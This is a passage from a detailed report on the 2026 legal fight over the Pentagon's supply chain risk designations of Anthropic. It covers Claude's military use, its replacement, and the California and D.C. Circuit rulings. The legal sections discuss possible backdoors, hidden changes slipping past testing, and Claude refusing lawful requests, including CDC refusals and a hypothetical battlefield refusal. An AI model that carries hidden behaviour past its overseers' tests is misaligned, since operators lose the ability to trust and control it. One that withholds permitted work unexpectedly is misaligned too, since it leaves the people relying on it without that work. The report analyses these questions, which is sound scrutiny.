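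The Pentagon had a practical reason to want the same terms from every company. CDR Salamander, a military blogger who served at the coalition headquarters in Kabul, compared Anthropic's restrictions to the "national caveats" that allied governments placed on their troops in Afghanistan. In the blogger's example, a planner might have 2,500 soldiers in a district but be free to send only 100 from one country into combat. A commander using eight companies' models, each with its own list of exceptions, could face the same problem.

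Others suspected that the Pentagon was also using the new suppliers to put pressure on Anthropic. Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, raised this in a letter to Hegseth on 6 July, citing a New York Times report that officials hoped the deals would push the company to drop its reservations. She requested the full contracts and asked whether any of the eight companies had received terms that the Pentagon had not offered Anthropic. She also asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model, and whether any official had discussed the award with the president's son Donald Trump Jr.

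### Protests at OpenAI and Google

Many Google and OpenAI employees sided with Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that nearly 900 of them signed an open letter urging their companies to refuse to let the government use their AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous killing. Some employees of both companies also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court.

On 7 March Caitlin Kalinowski, who ran OpenAI's operations teams for hardware and robotics, resigned. In a post quoted by Oreskovic (2026), she wrote that AI has "an important role in national security" but objected to surveillance without judicial oversight and killing without human authorization. She thought these questions "deserved more deliberation than they got". Some reports called her the head of OpenAI's robotics work, but The Decoder (2026) later corrected this, noting that other people led the robotics and consumer hardware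 divisions.

More than 600 Google employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on 27 April to oppose the classified deal. More than 20 of them were directors or vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The employees warned that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Google agreed to the deal that week. It said it was proud to support national security and listed uses such as logistics, translation and cybersecurity.

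In 2018 a similar revolt had made Google give up Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over the project, told the Fortune reporter that layoffs had since weakened the staff and that the company had shut down many of the internal mailing lists employees had used for organizing. Google also had less reason to fear standing out, because its competitors had already signed. In February 2025 it had dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons.

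Tillipman attributes OpenAI's March revision to the public backlash, including the employees' letter and a customer boycott that helped make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's store. Google's employees had no such boycott to support them. Google's management still kept some ethical limits. Tom's Hardware reported that the company left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review.

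### Claude in the Iran war

The United States went to war with Iran within a day of the ban. Claude was still running in the Maven Smart System and generating proposed targets for the campaign, according to Washington Post reports cited by Tillipman. The Post also reported that commanders had become so dependent on the model that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it if Anthropic tried to withdraw it.

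In early March, Amodei said his main priority was that troops should not lose important tools "in the middle of major combat operations" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026). Using Claude to propose targets didn't break Anthropic's two restrictions as long as a person decided whether to attack, so the Pentagon could have fought this part of the war under Anthropic's old terms.

During the war a strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Amnesty International concluded that it was an unlawful American attack that killed 156 people, 120 of them children. Human Rights Watch said it should be investigated as a war crime. These are the conclusions of human rights groups, not a court.

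Nobody has established that Claude had anything to do with the strike. The reports about Maven make it possible, but a system that proposed many targets may not have proposed this one, and Maven also contains other software. Amodei told Bloomberg in June that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but that any such use would not have violated the company's red lines.

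His ignorance is believable, since Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts. His second point shows how narrow the restriction on weapons was. A person can approve a terrible target suggested by software, especially when there are many to get through, and neither Anthropic's terms nor OpenAI's would prevent that. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has asked Congress to require that operators get at least five seconds to consider an AI weapon's target, Axios reported. That might stop someone from approving targets automatically, but it is not enough time to find out whether a building is a school.

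### Removing Claude

Trump had given the Pentagon six months, until 27 August, to stop using Claude. The 5 March order from the Pentagon's chief information officer allowed 180 days, until about 1 September. A judge suspended the measures on 26 March, but another designation stayed in force and the Pentagon kept removing Claude.

The Pentagon was slow to replace Claude. It was still using Claude in late April, and in June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Even GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform that did not depend on Claude, was slow to get new models. Hegseth had announced in January that the military would use xAI's Grok, but Grok and ChatGPT did not join the platform until 31 August, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise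 genAI portal* (2026).

Trump's August deadline passed with the work unfinished. On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the move was complete and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also said that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He did not say whether the 90% referred to systems, users or the amount of work. On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", including in Maven.

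Michael said the change had "been great", and that Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok far faster than both. But he had arranged the switch and so had reason to praise it, and he may have been unfairly comparing new versions of ChatGPT with a Claude model that the Pentagon was phasing out. An anonymous official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed features missing from GenAI.mil, such as a connection to email, so the complaint is weak evidence about which model is best.

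The delay supports the Pentagon's main worry. The Pentagon took seven months to replace one company's model, even with the president's order, a defense secretary determined to carry it out and several willing suppliers. If Anthropic had been able to withdraw Claude in March and had wanted to, it could have seriously disrupted a war. Michael admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", because the supplier might also have fallen behind its competitors.

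But the Pentagon could have reduced this dependence without banning any supplier. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes a design in which every model sends its output in the same format to software that the military owns. That software would contain the rules about what needs human approval, keep the records and choose a substitute if a model became unavailable, so the model's maker would control none of these functions. Officials could then change suppliers without rebuilding the rest of the system.

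Wei and Shu have not tested the design. It would not make models interchangeable, because two models can give different advice about the same crisis. Having several suppliers therefore helps only if the military has tested the substitute before needing it.

### What the ban cost Anthropic

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that, on the day of the ban, the government's measures seemed likely to cost Anthropic billions of dollars in potential revenue, and the company later gave the court a similar warning. The expected loss depended mostly on the sweeping order in Hegseth's post, and the judge's March ruling protected the company from that order.

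Alexander Harstrick, whose firm J2 Ventures invests in defense startups, said that ten of its companies had stopped using Claude for defense work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. The companies were being cautious because they depended on large military contracts. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reported that generals and investors also began calling small AI companies that hoped to take Anthropic's place. 1789 Capital, an investment firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., abandoned a plan to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in Anthropic.

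The Pentagon contract itself mattered little to Anthropic's finances. The company's annualized revenue had grown by about $7 billion between October 2025 and the ban. At that pace, about two days of growth would have replaced the contract's $100 million a year. The ban also brought Anthropic publicity and new users, though many people who download a free app never pay for it.

Anthropic's larger loss was its position inside the military. By October, officials had rebuilt the Pentagon's classified systems around the company's competitors. To return, Anthropic would have to persuade officials to rebuild those systems again.

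## The California case, March to August 2026

On 9 March, ten days after the ban, Anthropic sued the Pentagon and other federal agencies in San Francisco and filed a second case with the D.C. Circuit. It needed two cases because Hegseth had used two laws to declare it a supply chain risk. Anyone challenging a designation under section 4713 must file directly in the D.C. Circuit, as Parloff explained in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Section 3252, the older and narrower law, has no such rule, so Anthropic could challenge that designation in an ordinary trial court. It could also challenge Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors there.

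The California case went to Judge Rita Lin, a Biden appointee. Anthropic made five claims. It said the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its speech, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond. It also said Hegseth had broken section 3252 and the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts cancel agency decisions that are unlawful or badly reasoned. Finally, it said Trump had no power to issue his order and the agencies had no authority to carry it out. Anthropic argued that the case mattered to every contractor whose views the government dislikes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

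### What section 3252 allows

In 2010, Congress passed the law that became section 3252, because it feared that a global computer industry had left military networks open to attack. A hostile government might, for example, get a supplier to hide malicious code in a part used in a missile system. The law lets the defense secretary exclude such a supplier without the procedures the government normally follows before barring a contractor.

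The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it or otherwise subvert it, in order to spy on it or disrupt it. In 2012 the Pentagon described these adversaries as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Anthropic was still the only American company designated a supply chain risk in September 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

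The secretary has to take several steps first:

1. He must consult purchasing officials. The Pentagon's own regulations add that the under secretary for intelligence must assess the risk.
2. He must decide in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.
3. He must notify committees of Congress and explain which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work.

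The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Hegseth had not done this properly. Although Emil Michael was the under secretary for research and engineering, he wrote the risk assessment, and he did so while negotiating with Anthropic. He said that reorganizations in 2025 had given his office responsibility for assessing AI, but he did not say that anyone had changed the regulation. Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but he did not name any he had considered. His six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss the alternatives either.

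The government called these errors harmless. Lin replied that Hegseth might have decided differently with better information, and that nobody could know what Congress would have done. But the errors would have been easy to correct. At the July hearing, the government's lawyer, James Harlow, said the Pentagon would probably fix any such problems and reach the same decision. Anthropic therefore needed to show that it did not fit the law's definition.

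Section 3252 also covers only the military's national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons. The secretary can keep a supplier's products out of those systems even when another contractor would provide them. But the law gives him no power over other agencies or the rest of a contractor's business. It does not apply to the boot company that uses Claude to answer customers' emails.

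The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order that contractors end all business with Anthropic. It asked Lin to treat the order as having no legal effect because Hegseth had no authority to issue it. But he had not withdrawn it, and at a hearing in March the government's lawyers would not agree to an injunction against it. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce the order quietly by not giving new contracts to companies that disobeyed. Several law firms had already suggested that defense contractors reconsider their ties to Anthropic.

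### The injunction of 26 March

On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects one side until the judge decides the case. In a 43-page opinion, she rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government could label an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026).

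The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred the government from enforcing Trump's order, Hegseth's order or the section 3252 designation. Lin required Anthropic to post a bond of only $100. Such a bond compensates the other side if the injunction turns out to be wrong, so the small sum suggests she did not expect the government to lose much. She did not order anyone to use Claude, and the Pentagon could still switch to other suppliers by any lawful means available to it before the ban.

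Lin delayed the injunction for a week so that the government could appeal. It appealed on 2 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI* (2026). The appeal went to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but the government did not ask for an emergency order suspending the injunction. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al* (2026) reported that Lin refused to pause her own case in the meantime. She therefore reached her final judgment before any higher court had reviewed her reasoning.

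Groups that often disagree about regulation supported Anthropic. The libertarian Cato Institute, the technology industry group Chamber of Progress and the free speech group Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression joined the digital rights group EFF in the *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

By then both sides had asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. Lin heard their arguments on 30 July and issued a 59-page judgment on 27 August, mostly in Anthropic's favor.

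### Could Anthropic interfere with Claude?

The government's case rested on Michael's four-page memorandum, dated 2 March. He mainly feared that Anthropic would disable Claude, or "alter the behavior of the model", during a military operation if the company thought the Pentagon had violated one of the two restrictions. He described Claude as a black box that might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". A backdoor is a secret way into a system that bypasses its normal controls.

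Michael did not explain how Anthropic could do any of this. The company answered with a sworn declaration from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, and the government offered no evidence against his account. A finished model is essentially a very large file of numbers that don't change with use. Anthropic can't access the model after handing it over, so it can change how Claude behaves on a military system only by supplying a replacement. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests on that replacement, and the Pentagon decides whether and when to install it.

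The same evidence refuted Michael's concern about "drift", his term for the possibility that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. An installed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot add data to it, though its knowledge of the world will go out of date.

In a declaration of 17 March, Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, in a second declaration, he discussed only the danger from new versions. By the summer the government's lawyers were saying that access to installed models was not the Pentagon's "true concern". Lin saw this change as a sign that officials had decided first and looked for reasons afterward.

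The remaining argument was that Anthropic could tamper with the next model before delivering it. According to Parloff's account of the July hearing, Harlow said the Pentagon can take a rifle apart to check that the maker followed its instructions, but can't do that with an AI model. The military needs the latest models, and each new one gives the developer another chance to add a limit without telling anyone.

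Testers can only see how a model responds to the situations they think of, and it might behave differently in others. The government offered no evidence that the Pentagon's tests were inadequate, but it is hard to prove that any test would catch a well-hidden change.

However, every AI company poses this problem. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, and Lin noted that many suppliers of ordinary military software could also hide something in an update. The Pentagon had been auditing its copies of Claude for malicious changes and did not claim to have found any. To justify singling out Anthropic, the Pentagon had to explain why it was more likely than its competitors to commit sabotage.

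### The reasons for distrust

Harlow agreed at the hearing that a loss of trust was not enough by itself and that the Pentagon needed "articulable facts", meaning specific reasons it could state. He and Michael offered five such reasons.

Michael wrote that Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto" by insisting on contract limits stricter than the law, and that this met the definition in section 3252. Lin disagreed because that section is about secret sabotage, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. A supplier that says in advance what it won't allow gives the Pentagon a chance to buy elsewhere.

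The claim about an "approval role" came from the disputed meeting of 4 December. Even by Michael's account, the company was offering to relax its terms in particular cases if officials called it first. Asking for a call is not evidence that a company would secretly damage a system, though the call might be unworkable in an emergency.

**Hostility in the press.** Michael complained that Anthropic had used the talks for publicity and had become "increasingly hostile". Harlow correctly argued that courts can treat speech as evidence of intent. A public threat to disable Claude would have been strong evidence. But Amodei had said publicly that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and had privately offered to help it change suppliers.

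An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, apparently the Venezuela raid. Harlow told Lin that the executive was asking whether the use was proper, and that the question had also worried the contractor. Harlow said the exact words were not suitable for the public record, so Lin could not check his reading of them. Nobody claimed that Anthropic had tried to stop the operation.

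In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Harlow argued that a similar refusal in a war could cost lives. Lin found no sign that the agency thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or even carelessly. The episode is a good reason to test Claude thoroughly before relying on it, but it has little to do with sabotage.

Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, argued that a company planning to sabotage the military would promise whatever the Pentagon wanted and then do its damage, rather than start a public argument about its contract. He was probably right about a company that already had such a plan, but a company could also refuse openly and turn to sabotage later because it was angry at losing. The government said it feared roughly this, but it had no evidence that anyone at Anthropic was considering it.

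### The timing and the email of 4 March

Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday. Michael's memorandum was dated the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on Tuesday. The only earlier supporting document was a contractor's background report dated 26 February, two days after Hegseth first threatened the designation. Lin found no evidence in it of the risks Michael described.

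On Wednesday 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here". He included new contract language and hoped it would work, because he was running out of time. Two days earlier he had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". Lin found the two statements very hard to reconcile. By the time she ruled, the government was also discussing joint work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos.

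The government argued that the email helped its case, because officials who wanted to punish Anthropic for speaking out would have stopped negotiating after Amodei's public statement. Lin thought officials had negotiated with Anthropic and punished it at the same time. In her view, they wanted to make a public example of the company and might then have made a deal with it quietly.

Another explanation is that Hegseth was using the designation to get better terms and would have lifted it once Anthropic signed. That would help explain the email, but it would not make the designation lawful, because Section 3252 is for preventing sabotage and a saboteur would be just as dangerous after signing a contract.

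### The retaliation test

To win its First Amendment claim, Anthropic had to prove that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by showing that it would have taken the same action without the speech.

The government argued that bargaining over a contract is not speech. But Amodei had also published an essay, given a newspaper interview and issued a public statement about how the government should use AI. Lin cited *Janus v. AFSCME*, a 2018 Supreme Court decision that treated a union's bargaining with a state as speech on matters of great public concern. The government did not dispute that its measures were severe enough to discourage speech. Trade groups told the court that their members feared the same treatment.

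Most of the evidence of motive came from the officials themselves. Hegseth began his post by accusing Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and then attacked its "rhetoric". In the memorandum, Michael cited the company's public quarrel with the Pentagon as a reason not to trust it. An official worried only about secret tampering would have little reason to mention the company's statements to the press.

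The hardest issue was whether the government would have acted against Anthropic without the company's public statements. Its lawyers said the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the terms privately. They noted that the company had campaigned for AI safety for years and that the government acted against it only after it turned down the contract.

Lin gave several reasons for rejecting this. The two restrictions had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude and gave Anthropic security clearances. The private emails were respectful, and nobody raised a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. The penalties came the day after Amodei's statement.

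The government's lawyers had also argued that Anthropic could tamper with a future model whatever contract it signed. Lin took this as an admission that signing would not have saved the company. That inference is doubtful, because Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February had offered to spare Anthropic if it signed. The ultimatum came two days before Amodei's public statement, which suggests that a quiet refusal might have brought some penalty. However, news reports about the dispute had already appeared, so publicity could have influenced Hegseth.

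It is much less likely that a quiet refusal would have brought the government-wide ban and the order to contractors as well. The government had the burden of proof on this point but produced no evidence from before the dispute became public that officials were considering such measures.

### The Pickering balance

The government has more freedom to respond to speech by the people it employs. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a school board dismissed a teacher for criticizing it in a letter to a newspaper. The Supreme Court sided with the teacher but said that courts should weigh an employee's right to speak against the government's interest in doing its work efficiently. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Court extended this approach to independent contractors.

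For example, if the Army pays a company to run its recruiting campaign and the company's chief executive tells young people not to enlist, the Army has a good argument for ending the contract. The executive has a right to say it, but the Army needs a company that can do the job.

Harlow wanted Lin to use the Pickering balance because it would have given more weight to the Pentagon's need to trust its suppliers. She decided it did not apply because the government had gone far beyond managing a contract. Trump had told every agency to stop using Claude, and Hegseth had ordered private companies to stop dealing with Anthropic. Harlow had largely conceded the point about Hegseth's order at the hearing, when he said a ban on business unrelated to government contracts would look more like regulation.

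Lin added that Anthropic would have won under Pickering too. Preventing sabotage is an important interest, but the measures went much further than this required, and officials' actions suggested they did not really fear sabotage.

She also asked Harlow whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. He said the Supreme Court had never recognized a dislike of criticism as a legitimate interest, but he would not answer yes or no. Lin cited the exchange as a warning about where the government's argument could lead.

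Anthropic would have had a much weaker case if the Pentagon had simply ended its own contract. Mongan accepted that Pickering could apply to ordinary purchasing decisions, and the Pentagon could have given the practical reason that it couldn't use Claude on the terms it wanted.

### Due process

The Fifth Amendment generally requires the government to give people notice and a chance to respond before it takes away something they have a right to. When the government damages someone's reputation, this protection applies only if it also takes away a legal right or benefit, a rule courts call "stigma-plus". Anthropic met both conditions because the government had called it a danger to the country and barred it from competing for federal work.

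Lin relied on a decision the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier, in a case brought by Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors. The Pentagon had put Hesai on a public list of Chinese military companies. The court held that, unless there is an urgent reason not to, the government must warn a company before listing it, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply at least in writing.

Anthropic received none of this. The Pentagon offered it 30 days to appeal after the designation had taken effect, and the company learned the factual basis for the decision only through its lawsuit. The government did not show that the matter was too urgent for a warning, and Hegseth had planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. Secrecy did not explain the lack of warning either, since the government later filed the whole record on the court's public website.

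Notice would probably have made a difference. Anthropic could have explained within days that it had no access to installed models, which would have removed the main danger described in Michael's memorandum. Hegseth might still have wanted to designate the company, but he would have needed a different reason.

### What the government won

The government won on some points. Lin rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by telling agencies to stop using a product. Anthropic had cited a few purchasing statutes but had not shown that the president clearly lacked the authority. His order was still unlawful as retaliation, so she could bar the agencies from carrying it out.

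Five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, defeated the claim that they acted without legal authority, because their steps against Claude appeared to be temporary. Four other defendants, including the Social Security Administration and the Federal Reserve's board, won on every claim because Anthropic had no evidence that they took part. The injunction also does not cover the Federal Housing Finance Agency's actions as legal manager of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

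More importantly for the Pentagon, it could still choose its suppliers. Lin canceled the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's order to contractors, and she permanently barred the agencies from punishing Anthropic under Trump's order. But any agency could still end its contracts with Anthropic under the ordinary rules. Harlow had told her in July that the Pentagon would finish removing Claude by 30 September, and the judgment did not prevent that. The separate designation under section 4713 also remained in force, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it in September.

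Lin refused to delay her ruling for a week, noting that the government had obeyed the March injunction for five months without identifying any harm from it. Fortune (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight the judgment. It is unclear whether the government has appealed. Its April appeal concerned only the temporary injunction, so it would normally need to file a new appeal to challenge the permanent order. The usual deadline for appeals in cases involving the federal government is 60 days after the final judgment.

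### Criticism of the ruling

Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, criticized the ruling the next day. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agreed with Lin that the government can't end a court's review just by mentioning national security, and he accepted that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business. But he thought a company should not let the military come to depend on its product while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". The institute had argued in the Washington case that this arrangement is dangerous even if the company intends no sabotage.

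Thayer is right about the danger. If Claude refuses a lawful request during a battle, Anthropic's good intentions don't make the troops any safer. Commanders also need to know before an operation which tasks the model will do, and a supplier's vague terms make that harder to know.

Thayer's argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, and Lin allowed it to do that. It is a weaker reason for using section 3252, because Congress wrote that law about adversaries who might subvert a system, and the risk Thayer described exists without an adversary. Congress could pass a law against suppliers who attach conditions to military products.

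The government had a better reply, which was that if the Pentagon only ends its own contract with Anthropic, another company could still build Claude into something the Pentagon buys. Lin answered that Michael had not mentioned this problem in his memorandum and that ordinary purchasing rules already deal with subcontractors. Her example was a rule against certain subcontracts with companies that the government has suspended or barred. It is not very convincing, because the rule exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, which might include Claude.

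The Pentagon could probably solve most of the problem by specifying in a contract which AI models the contractor may use in a particular system. That would take more work than one order covering every system, and officials might miss some uses. But section 3252 required Hegseth to consider such measures and explain to Congress why they would fail, which he had not done.

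## The Washington appeals case, March to November 2026

Lin's judgment did not affect the designation under section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, because only the D.C. Circuit can review a designation under that law. Anthropic petitioned the court on 9 March, the day it sued in San Francisco, and lost by two votes to one on 25 September. The judges in Washington considered much the same facts as Lin but applied a broader law.

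### The request for a stay

On 11 March Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the designation until it decided the case. Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on 8 April, thirteen days after Lin granted Anthropic temporary protection in California. The three judges did not decide whether Hegseth had acted lawfully. They called the legal questions "novel and difficult", found little case law to guide them, and compared the harm each side would suffer.

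The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover. But they could not tell how much, because Amodei had said publicly that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of customers, and had told employees that the public saw the company as "the heroes". They also thought a stay would force the military to keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" during an armed conflict, and they gave this more weight than "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

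This made a stay sound more drastic than it had to be. Lin's injunction had left the Pentagon free to change suppliers, and a stay could have done the same. The Pentagon was also still using Claude by its own choice. A stay might mainly have let contractors keep using Claude in their military work.

The order was a limited victory for the government, because the judges also wrote that Anthropic had raised "substantial challenges" and put the case on a fast schedule. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness", Fox News reported.

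### The hearing and the second petition

In the April order, the judges told both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect how its models work before or after delivery. They heard the case on 19 May. Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", Whitford (2026) reported for the legal news service MLex.

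Hegseth still had to decide whether to reconsider the designation. Anthropic had learned of the designation on 4 March but did not receive the supporting documents until 19 March. It then sent the Pentagon its objections, which Hegseth rejected on 3 June. The D.C. Circuit's docket shows that the judges combined a second petition from Anthropic with the first on 24 June and took further written arguments until August.

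### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

Section 4713 and section 3252 use many of the same words, but the differences decided the case.

| | Section 3252, the California case | Section 4713, the Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
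| The result | Someone spies on the system, or denies, disrupts or degrades its use | Someone spies on the product, or denies, disrupts or "otherwise manipulate[s]" its use |
| What the law protects | The military's national security systems | Information technology that federal agencies use |
| Where a supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

An analysis in Lawfare, a website about national security law, describes the terms in section 3252 as "espionage verbs". Congress passed the law after foreign spies used a USB drive to put malicious software on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic argued that section 4713 was also about hostile states and other bad actors, and that an American company with no ties to them could not be a supply chain risk.

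Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, rejected that argument, relying mostly on the meanings of two verbs. He read "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court.

With those meanings, the rest follows quickly:

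1. Anthropic is "any person", however friendly it is to the United States.
2. It trains Claude to follow certain principles and refuse certain tasks, so it arranges the product's design.
3. When Claude refuses a task, it declines to allow a use that the Pentagon wants.

Anthropic therefore fit the definition through something it did openly and advertised to customers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the opinion at length, reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

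The same argument fails under section 3252, because Anthropic is not an adversary and openly training a model does not subvert it. The majority could therefore write that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about that law, even though it reached the opposite result.

The wording gives the majority some support, because Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one of the verbs, which suggests that the others do not require malice. But if "manipulate" covers any skillful control, it describes what every software company does to its own product.

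### Each new version of Claude

Anthropic told the court that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" in Claude. The majority answered that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The Pentagon will need newer versions of Claude, and Anthropic shapes each one through training.

Lin had heard a similar argument and replied that the Pentagon tests every version before installing it. The argument is stronger under section 4713, which does not require the Pentagon to show that anyone might commit sabotage. Suppose one version of Claude ranks enemy radar sites by importance. Anthropic trains the next version to be more careful about civilians, and that version refuses to rank sites near towns. If the testers never tried such a case, an officer may discover the refusal during a battle, even though nobody at Anthropic meant to obstruct the military.

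OpenAI and Google could make the same mistake, so this reasoning does little to explain why the Pentagon excluded only one company.

Another difficulty is that the D.C. Circuit's summary of the case relied on both the refusals that Anthropic had trained into Claude and the two restrictions in the contract, which are separate issues. The refusals that the government described in California concerned the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, not surveillance or weapons. If Amodei had accepted the "all lawful uses" clause, Claude's existing training would not have changed. The clause would have given the Pentagon a stronger basis for demanding changes to later versions, but it would not have removed the risk of an unexpected refusal.

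### The clean break and the late notice

Before excluding a supplier, an agency head must decide in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". A less intrusive measure might have been to ban Claude from weapons systems but let contractors keep using it for paperwork. The majority held that Hegseth could make "a clean break" because examining every contractor's use of Claude would have caused delay, expense and uncertainty.

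That argument would be strong if Claude had posed an immediate danger, but the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove the model and took about seven months. During that time, officials could have examined how at least the largest contractors used it. Anthropic had pointed out in March that the Pentagon wanted the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding contractors to use it.

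The law also requires notice and a chance to respond before the exclusion, unless "an urgent national security interest" justifies a delay. Hegseth claimed urgency and gave notice afterward. The majority held that any error was harmless, so it did not need to decide whether the law allowed the delay. It reasoned that an earlier hearing would have made no difference, because Anthropic had since seen the evidence, answered it and lost.

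This reasoning assumes that Hegseth would have given the same answer in February as he did in June. By June he had publicly accused the company of betrayal, the Pentagon was replacing its product, and both were defending the decision in court. An official who hears objections before deciding can still change his mind without embarrassment. But Hegseth had made his threat to Amodei in person three days before carrying it out, so Anthropic knew roughly what was coming.

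The majority also rejected the claim that the late notice violated the Fifth Amendment. It held that the need to act quickly allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic first and hear from it afterward. Lin had found no such need, partly because the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude.

### A refused contract term

On the First Amendment, the majority agreed with Anthropic that its advocacy of AI safety was protected speech and that excluding it from the Pentagon's supply chain was a serious penalty. But the judges saw "no causal connection between the two".

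Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints an argument based on the order of events. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon still bought more from it during 2024 and 2025. In January 2026 Amodei published his long essay on the dangers of AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. Hegseth acted only after Amodei had refused the clause.

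The majority played down Hegseth's insults, writing that "pungent" posts seldom help a court decide whether an official acted lawfully. It pointed out that in the same post he had also complained about how Anthropic did business and demanded access to its models "for every lawful purpose". In the majority's view, the dispute was about a contract, and the First Amendment did not oblige the Pentagon to keep a supplier it considered risky.

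### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson thought the court should have decided the case on section 4713's definition of a supply chain risk alone. She concluded that Anthropic did not meet that definition, so Hegseth had no power to exclude it under that law and she did not need to decide the First Amendment claim.

Because Congress had listed "manipulate" after sabotage and malicious tampering, she thought it meant something similar: "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". People often read lists this way. If a kennel bans anyone who might "kick, poison or otherwise handle" the dogs, most people wouldn't take the ban to cover the vet, even though vets handle dogs.

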